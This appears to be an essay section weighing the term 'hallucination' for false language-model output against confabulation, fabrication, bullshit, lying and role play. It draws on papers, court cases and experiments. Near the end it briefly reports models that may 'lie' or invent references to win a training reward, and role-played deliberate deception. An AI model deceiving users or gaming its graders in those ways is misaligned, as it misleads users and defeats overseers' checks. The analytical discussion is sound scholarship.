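Many critics would object to calling GPT-3's reference to the Dunns' 1997 article a hallucination even if the model had some internal sign that the article did not exist. Some object that a text model perceives nothing, or that the word is the name of a symptom. Others think it implies a mind, excuses the companies that sell the models, or covers too many different faults. Another objection, which applies especially to GPT-3, is that the model produced true and false text in the same way.

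### Nothing to perceive

In psychiatry, a hallucination is something a waking person perceives when nothing in the outside world is there to cause it, such as a voice in an empty room. Critics argue from this definition:

1. A hallucination is a perception without an outside cause.
2. Only something that can perceive can have one.
3. A language model computes probabilities for tokens, and there is no evidence that it perceives anything.
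4. Its false statements are therefore not hallucinations.

Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu object in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) that a language model has no sense impressions and no beliefs in the conventional sense. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, the philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) add an objection that would hold even if a model could perceive. People hallucinate while perceiving the world, but writing a reference means producing language, which cognitive scientists treat as a kind of action. A person can hallucinate without writing or saying anything, or write a false reference despite having perfect eyesight.

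The word can be defended as a metaphor, since nobody thinks GPT-3 saw a journal article that wasn't there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* justifies the metaphor on the grounds that a hallucination feels real and is hard to tell apart from other perceptions, just as false text looks well founded and is hard to spot. But a hallucination deceives the person who has it, while an invented reference deceives the reader.

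Pantsar and Fabry accept that "hallucination" is a metaphor but argue that it is a bad one. A good metaphor uses something familiar to explain something less familiar, as when people who are thinking slowly call themselves "a little rusty". They think "hallucination" fails for three reasons: the two things being compared are too different, their parts don't correspond, and hallucination is itself unclear.

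Pantsar and Fabry's third objection is the weakest. Researchers do disagree about what counts as a hallucination, but a metaphor can work without an exact definition. Their own example of a metaphor that fails this way is "life is hell", which most people understand even though religions describe hell very differently.

The perception argument is also weaker against some older uses of the word. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces the word to a 1982 report by John Tait, a few years before Mjolsness's work on fingerprints. Tait wrote about a "hallucination of matches" in FRUMP, an early text-processing program that could find what it expected in a text regardless of what the text said. This is an error in reading the input, so it is fairly close to misperceiving. The summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London contains a similar error, but the Dunn and Dunn reference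 does not, because Sharples had not given GPT-3 any document to misread.

### A symptom of illness

Søren Østergaard, a psychiatrist, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre, raised the best-known medical objection in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023. They called the word an imprecise and "highly stigmatizing metaphor". The Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* summarizes their position more cautiously, describing the term as potentially stigmatizing.

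Hallucinations are among the best-known symptoms of schizophrenia. When engineers and journalists use the word for confident nonsense from a machine, they link the symptom to unreliability and danger. Readers may then think of people who hear voices in the same way, and many of those people already face prejudice.

Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, also objected to the word in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2023. Teva Brender, the doctor whose article he was criticizing, agreed that it was stigmatizing and said people should abandon it. The next month, *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023) warned that the term could stigmatize AI systems as well as patients. There is no reason to think prejudice hurts a program, though it might discourage doctors from using a helpful tool.

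The linguist Annette Gerstenberg takes a similar view, regarding the word as misleading and potentially stigmatizing, according to the University of Potsdam's *Zur kritischen Betrachtung des Begriffs Halluzination* (2025). She also considers it typical of a new field's early terminology.

One reply is that hallucinations are not always a sign of illness. For example, Pantsar and Fabry mention that people often have them after a bereavement. But stigma depends on what readers associate with the word, and the association with illness has not faded. An October 2026 paper on shopping chatbots, *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, still introduces the term by describing a person "in a pathological state".

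A better reply is that the critics have not shown any effect on patients. A researcher could test for one by having some people read an article about AI "hallucinations" and others read the same article with a different word, then asking both groups what they think of people who hear voices. Until someone runs that test, the argument rests on a plausible guess about readers. That guess may still be reason enough to avoid the word where "invented reference" would do as well.

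### A mind that is usually right

A person who hallucinates is usually in touch with reality the rest of the time. Critics argue that the word therefore gives a model too much credit:

1. To say that a model hallucinated implies that it normally perceives or understands the world correctly.
2. A model only continues text according to patterns and has no such understanding.
3. People who accept the implication will trust its other statements too much.

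Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, argues in the university's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?* that the word attributes intent, consciousness and "a default mode of operating rationally" to the model. He would call the false statements errors, like those in an economic forecast, which people expect and allow for. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the usage "appalling" because it treats software as if it were human. Murray Shanahan, another computer scientist, argues that such language encourages users and researchers to attribute cognitive processes to systems that complete statistical patterns.

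OpenAI conceded part of this in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report, which Pantsar and Fabry quote. OpenAI used the term but acknowledged that it may suggest human qualities and give people the wrong idea of how the model learns.

Pantsar and Fabry also respond to the objection that this is only a way of speaking. People can say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer without believing it, but they may take similar language about a chatbot literally. Someone might then turn to the chatbot for advice on an emotional problem and expect it to understand their situation.

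This risk is real, but it doesn't depend on the word "hallucination". In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a therapist using simple keyword rules. He had difficulty convincing some users that it was not human, though nobody had told them that it hallucinated. If fluent conversation is enough to make people imagine a mind, renaming one kind of error may not help much.

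Some of the proposed replacements also imply more of a mind than "hallucination" does. Lying, for example, requires knowing or believing something and intending to deceive. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, reject "hallucination" as misleading, then propose six terms from psychology, including "cognitive dissonance", "suggestibility" and "source amnesia". In one of their examples, the model Llama 2 described animals that eat dead matter and, when asked for a citation, invented a paper. They call this source amnesia, a condition in which a person remembers a fact but forgets where it came from.

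Berberette and colleagues state that language models lack consciousness and awareness. But they describe confabulation in a model as output produced "with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt". People don't intend to hallucinate, so "confabulation", as they describe it, implies an intention in the model that "hallucination", the word they reject, does not.

### Who takes the blame

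Critics object that the word shifts blame for the harm from false statements away from the people who could have prevented it and onto a program that cannot take responsibility. People don't choose to hallucinate, and nobody blames them for it, so a company that says its model hallucinated can make a false statement look like something that happened to the model. But the company chose how to build the model and released it knowing that it would produce false statements.

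In *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, published by the United Nations University in August 2025, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" by presenting a predictable failure as a charming, almost human quirk. Förster and Skop argue that technology companies use the metaphor to deflect responsibility. Pantsar and Fabry also suspect an economic motive, since a company in a competitive market has reason to disguise a weakness in its product.

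Pearson was sympathetic to this suspicion but wanted to know whether anyone had coined the term for that purpose. The early papers suggest that companies didn't invent the word as an excuse, though they may benefit from it today. Tait used it to criticize a program, arguing that a system isn't robust if it completely misreads a text without giving any sign of difficulty. He thought it would probably be better for such a system to produce no analysis.

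Two cases also provide some evidence about whether blame really shifts. Air Canada's support chatbot told a customer that they could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada tried to shift the blame as critics fear, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay damages. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent academic sources.

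OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement, but the judge ruled that Walters had not shown that OpenAI acted with negligence or "actual malice". Both tests concern the company's conduct, so they don't depend on what people call the error. The case was about legal liability, however, and the word "hallucination" could still make the public more forgiving.

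More technical language wouldn't necessarily prevent excuses either. Pantsar and Fabry argue that some mistakes are bound to happen given how chatbots work, and that users should be partly responsible for dealing with them. A company could defend itself with that argument at least as easily as with the word "hallucination".

### One name for different faults

The vagueness argument is more practical. Errors with different causes need different remedies, so people who call them all "hallucinations" may choose the wrong remedy. A database search can catch an invented reference, but not a summary that misrepresents its source. To catch that, someone has to compare the summary with the original. Neither remedy would correct the belief about knuckles and arthritis.

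Kim and colleagues tested whether such distinctions matter by comparing errors that some rephrasing of the question corrects with errors that no rephrasing corrects. When seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty detected an error, they corrected it 29.5% of the time for the first kind but only 3.9% of the time for the second. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the second kind. A single figure for all "hallucinations" would hide these differences.

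The line between the two kinds is not very firm, though. A typical question of the first kind got a correct answer in only 17% of 30 phrasings with one model and 13% with the other, so some of these questions may be only slightly easier than those that never got one. The classification also depends on the instructions. When Kim and colleagues added one that invited the reply "I don't know", the share of errors that counted as confident under every phrasing fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the others now counted as expressed uncertainty.

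Several audits confirm that researchers use the word inconsistently:

- *AI Hallucinations* collected definitions from papers in 14 databases and found no consistent usage.
- Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners in 2024. They found that definitions had drifted and that researchers' definitions differed from users' experience, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). About 40% of the researchers surveyed preferred "fabrication".
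- Kim and colleagues found that only 23% of 91 papers on hallucination treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Another 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most of those had never checked whether rephrasing the question would fix the error.

The 23% and 15% in the last audit measure different things, so a paper could belong to both groups.

A broad term can still be useful. Doctors use "fever" for many illnesses with different treatments, but they also look for the cause. Kim and colleagues similarly keep "hallucination" as a general term and divide it into types. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, from February 2026, does the same, although it describes existing definitions as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

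Changing the word would not solve the problem by itself. Pantsar and Fabry suggest plain descriptions such as "inaccurate" or "wrong", but these are even broader and would cover both the invented 1997 article and GPT-3's mistake in multiplying 1241 by 123. The audits therefore support defining the term more than replacing it.

### True and false text from one process

GPT-3 used the same procedure to name Thomas Jefferson as president in 1801 and William Penn as president in 1700. Critics argue that "hallucination" obscures this. The word implies a breakdown in normal perception, which suggests that GPT-3's true statements came from a sound process and its false ones from a faulty one.

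*Beyond Discrimination*, an article on AI in forensic psychiatry, links hallucinations to a "disruption" in the process that generates language, a view that critics of the word oppose. An article in The Wire Science argues that ChatGPT is "behaving exactly as it was designed to" if it claims that Mars has 2.5 billion inhabitants, because its design makes it guess when its data runs out.

The critics are right about GPT-3's procedure, since the model was working normally when it wrote the Dunn and Dunn reference. Kalai and Vempala's theorem also supports the critics by showing that a model can produce false statements because it predicts text well.

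But the same procedure can involve different internal states. A student in an exam may remember one date and guess another, but write both down in the same way. Later models show differences of this kind, such as the internal signals of false titles in Qwen2.5-32B. Fayyad's claim that these models "do not know the difference between a correct sequence and an error" is therefore too strong, at least if having information that tracks the difference counts as knowing it.

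Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to malfunctioning when it invents an answer, because a familiar name can wrongly switch off its default refusal to answer. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had no such safeguard, so the distinction between normal operation and malfunction fits some later chatbots better than it fits GPT-3.

The internal differences also don't separate true statements neatly from false ones. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it as consistently as a fact. GPT-3 could also produce a true statement by guessing, as it probably did when it answered that a computer had written Sharples's essay. A signal that the model was guessing would mark that answer as doubtful even though it was correct.

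Pearson suggests using "hallucination" as Mjolsness, Baker and Kanade did in image processing, for the whole process rather than its mistakes. All of GPT-3's output would then be hallucinated, and some of it would happen to be true. This would remove the misleading contrast between hallucinated and ordinary output, but readers who want to know which references exist would need another word for the ones that don't.

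### Borrowed words that cause no trouble

Many technical terms have lost their connection with their original meaning. People talk about computer viruses and bugs without thinking of biology or insects. Pantsar and Fabry cite a paper in which Floridi and Nobre call this "conceptual borrowing". For example, AI researchers took "neuron" from brain science, and brain scientists took "coding" from computing. Floridi and Nobre warn that such exchanges can end in a "conceptual mess", but people use most of these words without difficulty.

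The comparison with "virus" has limits. A computer virus copies itself and spreads between machines, so the metaphor suggests sensible precautions, whereas "hallucination" doesn't suggest looking up a reference. Calling a program a virus also doesn't reflect on people who have a virus, but the stigma argument is about people who hallucinate.

A stronger defence is that the word is established. Cambridge Dictionary made it word of the year, as *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions, and anyone looking for research on invented references will need it as a search term. Even Berberette and colleagues, who want to stop using it, put it in their title. This is a good reason to mention the word, but not necessarily to use it throughout.

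Defenders of the word can also argue that it is an effective warning that a fluent answer may be false, because it is short and memorable. "Error" may be too ordinary to have the same effect, though this needs evidence about how readers respond.

### Experiments on labels and warnings

There seems to be no published experiment in which people saw the same false output called by different names and then rated how much they trusted the model or blamed its maker. The claim that "hallucination" increases trust or reduces blame is therefore untested, as is the claim that it warns people better than other words. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes what users make of hallucinations as largely unmeasured.

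The closest experiment is in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). Inie, Druga and colleagues invented 16 products, including a shopping assistant and a self-driving vehicle, and wrote two short descriptions of each. One used human terms, for instance by saying that the system knows or decides, and the other avoided them. Across two studies, 954 participants saw two products of the same type, one described in each style, and chose the one they would trust more for their own use.

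Participants chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. The type of product seemed to matter more. In the first study, participants preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants but the plainer descriptions of drones. Two of the researchers, Nanna Inie and Emily Bender, have publicly criticized human-like descriptions of AI, so this is probably not the result they hoped for.

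This is some evidence against the idea that human-like language generally increases trust. But the products were imaginary, and participants had to choose one even if they trusted neither; some said they had picked the lesser of two evils. The descriptions also advertised what a product could do, while "hallucination" describes what goes wrong, so the word could have a different effect.

Research on warnings suggests a label may affect opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot designed to flatter and agree with its users. Each of the 2,610 participants saw either no label, a basic notice that they were dealing with AI, a warning about flattery, or a warning about both flattery and its effects. The basic notice made no measurable difference. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the system's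 performance, by 0.11 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) studied warnings about false statements from language models. But an experiment that compares a warning with no warning can't show whether "hallucination" works better in the warning than "error" or "invented". That would require comparing warnings that differ only in that word.

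In another study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing such errors had not changed their trust in language models, 20% said they trusted them slightly less and 31% significantly less. Some of those who lost trust had not known about the problem and apparently changed their minds during the survey, after seeing an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. A concrete example may therefore warn people better than any label, although the study did not compare the two.

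## Confabulation, fabrication, bullshit, lying and role play

Critics who want to drop "hallucination" have not agreed on a replacement. Each candidate suits some of GPT-3's inventions better than others, and three examples bring out the differences:

- The Dunn and Dunn reference: GPT-3 cited a nonexistent 1997 article in a student essay.
- The Egypt answer: Hofstadter and Bender asked when Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016.
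- The friend: a model continues a blog post by mentioning a chat with a friend. This is Beth Barnes's illustration rather than a saved output.

### Confabulation

In the medical sense, people confabulate when they produce a false memory without meaning to deceive. A patient who has spent a month in hospital might describe going to the office yesterday and sincerely believe it. Causes include harmful drinking and neurocognitive disorders, according to *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023).

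Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, applied the word "confabulation" to language models, hoping that a more precise metaphor would help researchers and the public. They say a model confabulates when it generates incorrect narrative details without recognising them as incorrect. They regard such details as mistaken reconstructions based on existing knowledge, expectations and context. The Dunn and Dunn reference looks much like such a reconstruction, since it combines two real surnames, their real field and the usual form of a citation.

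Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also prefers "confabulation". He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that people confabulate all the time, so he thinks the errors make models look more like people. Wiest and Turnbull argued for the word in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect the usual reasons for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". Confabulation doesn't involve the senses, so the word doesn't suggest that a model perceives things. The word also sounds more neutral and implies no malice. Healthy people confabulate too, often filling in the details of a story without noticing.

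Sui and colleagues go further and argue that confabulation can be valuable, because people use stories to make sense of incomplete information. To look for something similar in models, they trained a classifier to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1. They applied it to three dialogue datasets in which hallucinated replies were already labelled.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, truthful |
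|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored higher for storytelling in all three collections, but the difference was smallest in the one where ChatGPT wrote them. People wrote the hallucinated replies in FaithDial. The link between invention and storytelling is therefore clearer for human dialogue than for ChatGPT.

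"Confabulation" is also a clinical term, so people with memory disorders could object to the comparison as reasonably as people with schizophrenia object to "hallucination". Fewer readers know the word, which probably reduces the stigma for now, but that advantage would shrink if everyone began using it for chatbots.

"Confabulation" also presupposes a memory with a gap in it. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* runs into this problem because it describes confabulations as ill-grounded memories, but notes that models work from probabilities of words rather than memories of facts or events. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* is more careful. It bases the comparison on observable behaviour, since both patients and models fill gaps and keep a story coherent, and points out that models have no memory of life events. Some newer systems can store details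 about a user, but those details don't give the system a past of its own.

"Confabulation" fits some of these outputs better than others. GPT-3 had clearly stored some facts, so the Dunn and Dunn reference could reasonably count as filling a gap in them. The chat with a friend sounds the most like a patient's false memory, but the word fits it worst because the model has no past to misremember.

The Egypt answer is closer to a "semantic illusion" than to a confabulation. Clinicians do recognise confabulations that a question provokes, but here there was nothing to forget. Kim and colleagues named the semantic illusion after a trick question from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. GPT-3 rejected the Egypt question as nonsense when the prompt offered that reply as an option, so it may have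 missed a problem it was able to catch. But the option was also a hint, and Kim and colleagues' test doesn't allow hints.

### Two conflicting definitions of confabulation

Researchers who have adopted "confabulation" don't agree on what it means. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, and Kim and colleagues for confident errors that no rephrasing corrects. The two definitions conflict in some cases and agree in others:

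| Answers to the same question | Example | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | The target of the drug sotorasib | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Different each time, always wrong | Adam Kalai's birthday | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | A popular misconception | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

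DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, which is too few answers for Kim and colleagues' test. The middle row is therefore based on the assumption that more attempts would also have failed.

Farquhar and colleagues chose their term to separate arbitrary guesses from errors with other causes, such as false training text, because their detector works only on the guesses. Kim and colleagues based their choice on the clinical idea of a missing memory. They reason that if a model lacks a fact altogether, no change of wording should recover it.

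The label Kim and colleagues give an error depends on how many rephrasings someone tries, though. If one more rephrasing happens to produce the right answer, a confabulation becomes a semantic illusion, and no later test can reverse that. They acknowledge this and treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit on what a model can't retrieve.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* follows Farquhar and colleagues in describing confabulations as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated answers, and notes that others call them "fabrication". Readers who see that a new method "reduces confabulation" therefore have to check which errors it reduces. Neither definition can classify the Dunn and Dunn reference, because Sharples published only one attempt.

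### Fabrication and falsification

Robin Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, tried ChatGPT while planning a study of brain changes associated with antipsychotic drugs. He found it cordial and eager, and its suggestions mostly sensible if a little mundane, but it also cited sources that did not exist. In the title of his article, Emsley (2023) proposes calling these "fabrications and falsifications" rather than hallucinations.

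US rules on research misconduct define fabrication as making up data or results, and falsification as manipulating the research or changing or omitting results. The distinction is also useful for references. The 1997 article is a fabrication, while a real paper cited with the wrong authors is closer to a falsification. Walters and Wilder made nearly the same distinction when they counted nonexistent works separately from errors in references to real ones.

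But the same rules show why critics think the words suggest intent. An honest error is not misconduct, and a finding of fabrication requires that a researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Sui and colleagues, who want a word that doesn't imply malice, cite Emsley as support for not treating the output as fabrication, although his title uses that word.

An author can define "fabrication" so that it doesn't suggest an intent to deceive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* defines it as the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that don't exist, and says the term implies no human-like intent to deceive. It treats separately the case of a person who knowingly presents such output as genuine. But readers who see "the chatbot fabricated evidence" in a headline won't have seen the definition, and the phrase sounds like an accusation.

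"Fabrication" still describes the Dunn and Dunn reference better than "confabulation" does, because it specifies what is wrong without explaining how it came about. It also covers the friend, provided someone publishes the blog post as a true account. It only partly fits the Egypt answer, because Hofstadter and Bender invented the journey and GPT-3 invented the date.

### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" its technical meaning in a 1986 essay, which later became a short book. In his sense, a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, while a liar has to pay attention to the truth to steer people away from it.

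Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, but wants to seem sincere. Frankfurt considers that pretence essential to bullshit. He writes of the bullshitter, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*).

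In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and distinguish two kinds:

- Hard bullshit comes with an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- Soft bullshit comes without that intention.

They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and they argue as follows:

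1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, which aims at convincing text rather than accurate text.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to truth.

*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, explains more simply, for general readers, that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true.

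Their argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. Training selects some behaviours over others, a little like animal breeding, and some philosophers think that selection can give a thing goals. ChatGPT's goal would be to pass for an ordinary conversation partner with beliefs and purposes. If it has no such beliefs or purposes, it misleads people about what it is doing. The argument fits the GPT-3 of 2020 less well, because nobody had trained that model for conversation.

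Some users meet Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, whether or not machines have minds. A student who hands in the learning-styles essay without checking the 1997 article wants to look well read and doesn't care whether the reference is real. Sharples wasn't bullshitting, because he used the same text to show that the reference was false.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its output is true, and the same reasoning applies to GPT-3. The correct answer "Thomas Jefferson" for 1801 would be as much bullshit as the false answer "William Penn" for 1700. This position is consistent, but it makes "bullshit" a poor replacement for "hallucination", because a teacher who wants to mark the false references in an essay needs a term that doesn't also apply to the real ones.

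### Whether a program can be indifferent

Fisher broadly agrees with Hicks and colleagues but thinks their definition needs revising. They treat indifference as just the absence of an attitude. Even if that is right, Fisher argues, bullshitting also requires a speaker, and speaking usually requires intentions. Pebbles that happen to spell "hi" are not greeting anyone. If a language model has no intentions either, it doesn't say anything, so it can't be indifferent to what it says.

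She therefore defines the term by a missing procedure instead of a missing attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement without assessing whether it is true. Requests for fiction don't count, because people who ask for a story don't expect reliable information.

In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced an account set in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers, photographers and a soaked but good-natured Major. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher adds that other users could still get false accounts, although it looked as though ChatGPT had begun to check its output.

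By her definition, a model isn't bullshitting if a program checks its statements before releasing them, or if it passes on a statement retrieved from a source. The check doesn't have to be good, since people who rely on poor evidence aren't bullshitting either. A search system that repeated the plot of a nonexistent *Encanto* sequel from a fan site would therefore not be bullshitting. Riff, the application that recommended a nonexistent anthropology book, would be bullshitting if it generated the title without drawing on the web pages available to it.

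Fisher's definition fits the pond well but the three examples less well. It is unclear whether the half-sentence Sharples typed for GPT-3 to continue was a fact-seeking prompt, although adding the heading "References" comes close. Hofstadter and Bender phrased their question as a request for facts, but they already knew that Egypt had never crossed the bridge. Nobody asked the blogging model whether it had friends, so the invented chat probably falls outside the definition, even though it could mislead the blog's readers.

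Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, rejects the label "bullshit" for chatbot output. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards truth in pursuit of an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing lines is indifferent to whether they are true but isn't bullshitting, and Routledge thinks the same of a chatbot, which has no such motive. In the longer paper behind this article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he also argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education. That could be true even if the label were accurate.

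His point about motives works against hard bullshit but mostly doesn't apply to soft bullshit, because Hicks and colleagues defined the soft kind without any motive. Whether the soft kind should still be called "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense is then a question about usage. Frankfurt was making a moral criticism, which is strange to direct at a program without motives, though not at the people who build and use it.

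### Training for truth and internal signs of doubt

Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. A reader replied under the article that a compass becomes erratic near the pole. Next-token prediction is likewise least accurate in particular areas, such as facts that hardly anyone has written about.

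Hicks and colleagues reply that a human bullshitter is often right, because some truth makes bullshit more convincing. Accuracy above chance therefore doesn't prove any concern for truth.

The philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raised an objection in 2025 that is harder to explain away. They argued that some models have been trained further for correctness and appear to track truth as a result. In *Output first*, a talk on the debate, Wyatt sets out their case and agrees that calling such models wholly indifferent to truth is misleading.

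Hicks and colleagues' own argument for hard bullshit strengthens this objection. They suggest that selection during training can give a model something like a goal. If so, a developer who rewards only answers that match a checked list is selecting for truth, and truth becomes part of the goal. They can't easily accept that selecting for convincing conversation gives a model a goal but deny that selecting for accuracy does.

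How far the objection applies depends on what the training rewarded. Human raters who don't look up references may reward a plausible one, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a lucky guess. A model trained this way could do arithmetic accurately and still invent references, and it would be strange to call that model either concerned with truth or indifferent to it in general. GPT-3 in 2020 had no training of this kind, so the charge of indifference fits it better than it fits later systems.

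An internal signal of not knowing can count for or against the charge of bullshit, depending on whether it affects the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to name Michael Batkin's sport, a signal that the name is unfamiliar helps prevent a false statement. This is a crude form of the assessment Fisher's definition requires, though it concerns the name rather than the truth of an answer. But if a model has a signal that a title is false and writes the title anyway, the signal makes no difference to the reader. A person who ignored a doubt would be closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than one who had none.

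### Judging the output instead of the process

Gunkel and Coghlan would avoid these questions by applying "bullshit" to the text. They list flaws, such as falsity, exaggeration, illogicality and shallowness, that a reader can look for without a theory of machine minds. The word then applies to only some output. They also think Hicks and colleagues' comparison with a human bullshitter attributes too much to a model, because a careless person could have cared about the truth and it is doubtful whether a model could.

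Wyatt found that they had not said exactly when a text is bullshit, and supplied a definition. A statement that someone or something offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. In his example, he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and finds that none exist. By his definition the list is bullshit, but a review in which Claude identifies real flaws in the argument of one of his drafts is not.

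He separately defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Walters and Wilder's fabrication rates were 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. If a fabricated reference is bullshit and a real one isn't, GPT-3.5 was bullshitting when it wrote references and GPT-4 wasn't, though both produced them one token at a time. A programmer would find that distinction odd, but it might be useful to a reader deciding which references to check.

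The definition classifies the same text differently depending on who is asking. The Dunn and Dunn reference is useless to a student who wants to learn about learning styles, but it was one of the most informative lines in the output for Sharples, who wanted to know whether GPT-3 could write a student essay. The Egypt answer likewise gave Hofstadter the evidence he was looking for. Wyatt could reply that GPT-3 offered these lines as contributions to other inquiries, about learning styles and Egypt, but then he needs a way to decide what a program is offering.

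A larger problem is that honest mistakes can also fail to further an inquiry. Wyatt lists inaccuracy among the features that make a statement more likely to be bullshit. A careful doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis for good reasons might then be producing bullshit, though Frankfurt wanted to keep such cases separate. The output-based definition provides a word for bad output but removes most of the difference between "bullshit" and "wrong".

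### Lying

Philosophers usually define lying as making a statement to another person, believing it to be false, and intending the other person to believe it. GPT-3's inventions look like statements, and users read them as addressed to somebody. But GPT-3 doesn't meet the conditions about belief and intention, or at least nobody has evidence that it does.

GPT-3 lied about the Dunn and Dunn reference only if it believed that no such article existed. The consistency checks that worked on GPT-4 failed on the version of GPT-3 that Agrawal and colleagues tested, so we lack even weak evidence of such a belief. Reliable evidence of the belief wouldn't be enough to show that GPT-3 lied, either. A novelist believes that her characters never lived, but she isn't lying, because she doesn't intend readers to think they did.

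A base model that continues a blog post with an invented conversation with a friend is producing the kind of text bloggers write. Of the examples, this one looks most like lying, because a person who described a conversation they knew had never happened would normally be lying. Someone who publishes the post under their own name, knowing the conversation never took place, does meet all four conditions for lying.

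Training could in principle bring a model closer to lying. Farquhar and colleagues exclude cases in which a model "lies" (their quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward, because they think these have a different cause from arbitrary errors. Naboulsi looked for a related behavior, in which a model invents references because graders reward them, but the experiments were inconclusive. Fisher imagines a system that checks its statements and releases only the false ones. It wouldn't be bullshitting by her definition, but it might be doing something like lying.

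### Role play

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested a way to talk about belief and deception without attributing either to the model. In their 2023 article on role play in *Nature*, they describe a chatbot as playing a character, and only the character has beliefs and aims. False statements then fall into three groups:

- Making things up: the output is false, and neither a mistaken belief nor a dishonest aim of the character accounts for it.
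- Error in good faith: the character is honest, but the model's information is wrong or out of date. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions.
- Deliberate deception: the prompt calls for a dishonest character, such as someone selling cars for more than they are worth, and the model has the information that the character hides.

Repeating the question can help to distinguish an invented detail, which is likely to change between attempts, from an outdated fact, which should stay the same. A deceptive answer should change when the prompt asks for an honest character.

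Treating the output as role play explains the friend very well, because nothing is wrong with the sentence if the character is a blogger. It also explains the Egypt answer if the character is a quiz contestant who answers every question.

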